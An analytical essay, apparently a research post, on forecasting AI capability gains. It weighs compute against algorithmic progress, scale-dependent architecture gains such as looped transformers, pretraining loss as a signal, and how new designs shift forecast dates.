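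1. Put all models and benchmarks on one scale. A model's score is an S-shaped function of the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and a gap of zero gives 50%. The researchers fitted this function to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.
2. Estimate what compute alone is worth. Models in a family such as Llama 2 share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Within each of three Llama families, capability C rose with training operations F roughly as C = k × ln F + b, and k averaged 0.168.
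3. Attribute the rest to algorithms. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability each year. Adding 0.297 for algorithms gives 0.57, close to the paper's measurement of 0.55 at the frontier. On these figures, compute and algorithms contribute about equally.

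The split is very uncertain. The three families' central estimates of the yearly multiplier are 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The total is much better known, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 a year.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on a training run. By the Rosetta figures, a developer whose training runs never grew would need 26-fold algorithmic progress a year to keep pace with the frontier. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

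None of these estimates isolates architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) came closer by combining model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in models to a 3.7-fold increase. The gain from models, about 1.24-fold a year, includes better optimizers and learning rates as well as architecture.

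### Gains that grow with scale

Patel and Han's estimate may be too low for frontier models, which can use millions of times as much compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A mixture-of-experts design might give the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations, but by 4 at 10²⁵. That multiplier would rise by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute.

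*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how three designs improve with compute: a modern transformer, a "Retro" transformer without the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time). The paper traces much of past progress to a few changes whose value grew with scale, above all the move from LSTMs to transformers.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers, the most valuable architectural change on record, is a reason not to equate serial computation with capability. Transformers gave up the LSTM's chain of hidden states from token to token. This shortened the hidden serial computation for long texts, but it let developers train on all the tokens of a text at once.

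A change can also become more valuable with scale without altering the scaling exponent of a given design. The paper's example is the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Following Kaplan's rule put too much of each increase in compute into parameters, so the amount wasted grew with the budget.

Spreading the gain from a new architecture evenly over time can make a forecast wrong about timing, even when the size of the gain is fixed. Suppose a new architecture multiplies effective compute by 10 halfway through a decade. A forecaster who knows the total gain and spreads it evenly would multiply effective compute by 1.26 each year. The forecast would be 3.2 times too high just before the architecture arrives and 3.2 times too low just afterwards. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, each error equals about four months of progress.

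When the value of a new architecture grows with scale, the forecaster can also misjudge the cause of that growth. In Davidson's example, someone who measures progress only at the frontier sees the benefit of mixture-of-experts rise for years after its invention and might credit the increase to new ideas. Their forecast would then be too optimistic if compute growth slowed. *A Rosetta Stone* can't correct for this because it assumes that a given algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and there was too little data to test that assumption.

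Davidson thinks the distortion is small in the measurements that AI companies probably make every few months. Compute grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, which would raise the value of the hypothetical mixture-of-experts design by 5%. But outside forecasters don't have those measurements and often have to extrapolate from experiments at a tiny fraction of frontier scale.

### Would loss register a gain in serial reasoning?

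Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because it reflects the combined effect of compute, data and architecture, regardless of how much each contributes. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly when models get better at compressing text, which is equivalent to predicting it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about February 2027 and 0.68 in late March.

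But Pachocki says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. A forecaster can therefore use loss to estimate a date, but not to predict much about what models will be able to do.

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the 22-point gap in capability scores between GPT-4o and o3, which have similar loss. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured. Two of Anthropic's recent models show a smaller gap. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4.

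The relation between loss and ability also changes over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, when nearly all the company's progress came from later stages of training. The loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but 机器之心 reports that METR found Epoch AI's index has not sped up as much. Part of the faster fall in loss could also be an artefact, since OpenAI's test set is small and the company changed how it splits text into tokens.

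A gain in serial reasoning might barely lower the average loss. In the earlier example, a very large improvement on 1% of tokens lowered it by only 0.005, which equals 12 days of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. OpenAI's own measure uses test text from the company's codebase, as Cotra and Denain explain. The effect could be larger on that measure, because predicting code may require more dependent steps than predicting ordinary web text.

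When Saunshi's group trained looped and non-looped models with equal compute, the looped models had higher loss but did better on simple reasoning exercises. A forecaster who saw only the losses would have expected them to be worse at everything.

Some architectural changes also make losses hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a company that replaces next-token prediction with another training objective. DiffusionGemma, which refines whole blocks of text, is trained with such an objective. Even the losses of two next-token models may not be comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token.

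### Scenarios and track records

A scenario can give a date to a single invention, which a trend forecast has no natural way to include. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month. In March 2027 the company's researchers begin feeding a model's hidden states back into its early layers, so it can reason without writing everything down. Together with a breakthrough in training, this gives the company a model that codes better than any human.

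The design in the scenario resembles Coconut more than a looped transformer, so even if Astra has loops, the predicted break hasn't necessarily come early. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that developers had avoided feeding back hidden states because it made training inefficient. The Full-bandwidth Transformer has since removed much of that inefficiency in small models, but its gains were modest. A forecaster can still treat the scenario as one possible path, assigning one probability to the invention and another to its having an effect as large as the scenario describes.

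The date also depends on when developers choose to use a design. Larsen and colleagues warn that a limit on released or trained models leaves algorithmic progress unused, and that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. OpenAI reportedly restricted the looped part of Astra to keep its reasoning legible. If the company lifted that restriction, depth could rise suddenly without any new discovery.

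Past forecasts suggest that such breaks matter less for broad measures than for narrow ones. *A Rosetta Stone* tests its method by extending the capability trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. The researchers chose this date to make the test as hard as possible, since every later frontier model in their data was a reasoning model. Even so, the extrapolation only slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

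Forecasts of what models can do without writing out their reasoning did much worse. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the length of task models could complete without it had doubled roughly every year, but Astra has already far exceeded the related forecast for 2028. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the estimate for Astra is rough, but a forecaster who relied on a single smooth trend would have been misled far more on this narrower measure.

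### One forecast in three versions

A worked example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year from January 2027 and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. The forecaster wants dates for two goals:

- a broad level of capability that needs 27,000 times as much effective compute, which the trend reaches in January 2030
- a narrow serial test, with no written reasoning allowed, that needs twice the depth of current models, which the projected growth of depth reaches in June 2030

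If a developer releases a model in January 2028 that runs all its layers twice, a forecaster can treat the change as a one-time multiplier, a change in the scaling exponent or a threshold.

| Version | Effect of the new architecture | Broad goal | Serial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | January 2030 | June 2030 |
| One-time multiplier | Worth 1.22 times as much compute | December 2029 | May 2030 |
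| Change in exponent | Worth 1.9 times as much, rising by 7% a year | October 2029 | March 2030 |
| Threshold | Makes the serial test solvable | January 2030 | January 2028 |

The multiplier of 1.22 comes from *SMELT*'s highest estimate at 10²¹ operations, an 18% saving in compute. In the Rosetta formula, it raises b once and leaves k unchanged. It makes both dates three weeks earlier, because effective compute takes about that long to grow by 22%. The result barely depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. Using the lowest and highest values of k from the three Llama families, with the measured frontier trend of 0.55 a year, gives a shift of two to four weeks.

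Even three weeks may be too much, because the sixfold yearly multiplier already includes the usual architectural improvements. A gain of 22% is only about a ninth of a typical year's algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster should add only what exceeds the usual improvement.

The multiplier could also be much larger, or below 1. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was a factor of 10, which would bring the broad goal forward to April 2029. The dense looped model needed 1.7 times as much compute as an equivalent ordinary one, which would push the goal back to late February 2030.

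The exponent version uses the same study but lets the saving change with compute. *SMELT*'s estimated saving grew between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations, so the value of looping rose by about 10% for a tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued to 10²⁶ operations, looping would be equivalent to having 1.9 times as much compute. The trend corresponds to raising k from 0.168 to 0.175.

Extrapolating a trend from two scales across another five orders of magnitude is very risky, especially as *SMELT*'s estimate for 10²² operations is already very uncertain. If the value of looping grew as fast as in Davidson's invented example, looping would be worth 4.4 times as much compute at 10²⁶ operations, and the broad goal would move to June 2029.

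The threshold version gives the largest change, but only for the serial test, where the date moves forward by almost two and a half years. The multiplier and exponent versions don't show this change because they assume that success on the test follows effective compute. The threshold version also depends on strong assumptions: the test must need more depth than ordinary models have, the looped model must learn a method that uses all its passes, and the rules must prevent models from writing out their steps.

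A forecaster who can't choose between the versions should report both dates instead of averaging them. With an 80% chance of the multiplier version and a 20% chance of the threshold version, the average date for the serial test is November 2029, but neither version predicts success then. A more informative forecast would give a 20% chance of success in January 2028 and put most of the remaining probability around May 2030.

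### Observations that would select a version

The simplest way to check the threshold version is to use the depth that developers disclose. If a developer reports that a new model has the same effective depth as the previous one, a deeper forward pass can't explain its progress. If the reported depth has doubled, the model could have crossed a threshold, but the doubling doesn't show that it did, because a deeper model is also consistent with the multiplier and exponent versions.

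When developers don't disclose a model's depth, time per token can help set an upper bound on it. If each layer takes at least 0.1 milliseconds on the available hardware, a model that completes a forward pass every 10 milliseconds can't have more than 100 effective layers. Outsiders see the time between tokens, which can differ from the time between passes. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Faster chips and narrower layers can also offset the time that added depth takes. The measure works best for open-weight models, where researchers can control the hardware and software.

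Researchers need comparisons at equal compute on several scales to distinguish a fixed multiplier from a change in the exponent. At 10²³ operations, looping would still save 18% if the multiplier is fixed, but about 32% if the apparent trend in *SMELT* continues. Training a pair of models at that scale would take about a thousandth of the compute of two 10²⁶-operation runs, so a large developer could easily run the test. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data on how the value of their algorithms depends on scale, which would also help.

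A bend in a broad capability index would be much weaker evidence. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone* usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of the runs with no acceleration. On real data, it found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since about April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. The method can't identify the cause of an acceleration.

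Scores without written reasoning are the most direct test of a threshold, provided researchers compare models with similar loss and training. Task length should grow about 1.4-fold in six months if it follows the trend that Ward and colleagues found. Better pretraining or more parallel work could also cause a larger increase, so researchers would need scores broken down by problem length and, for a looped model, by number of passes.
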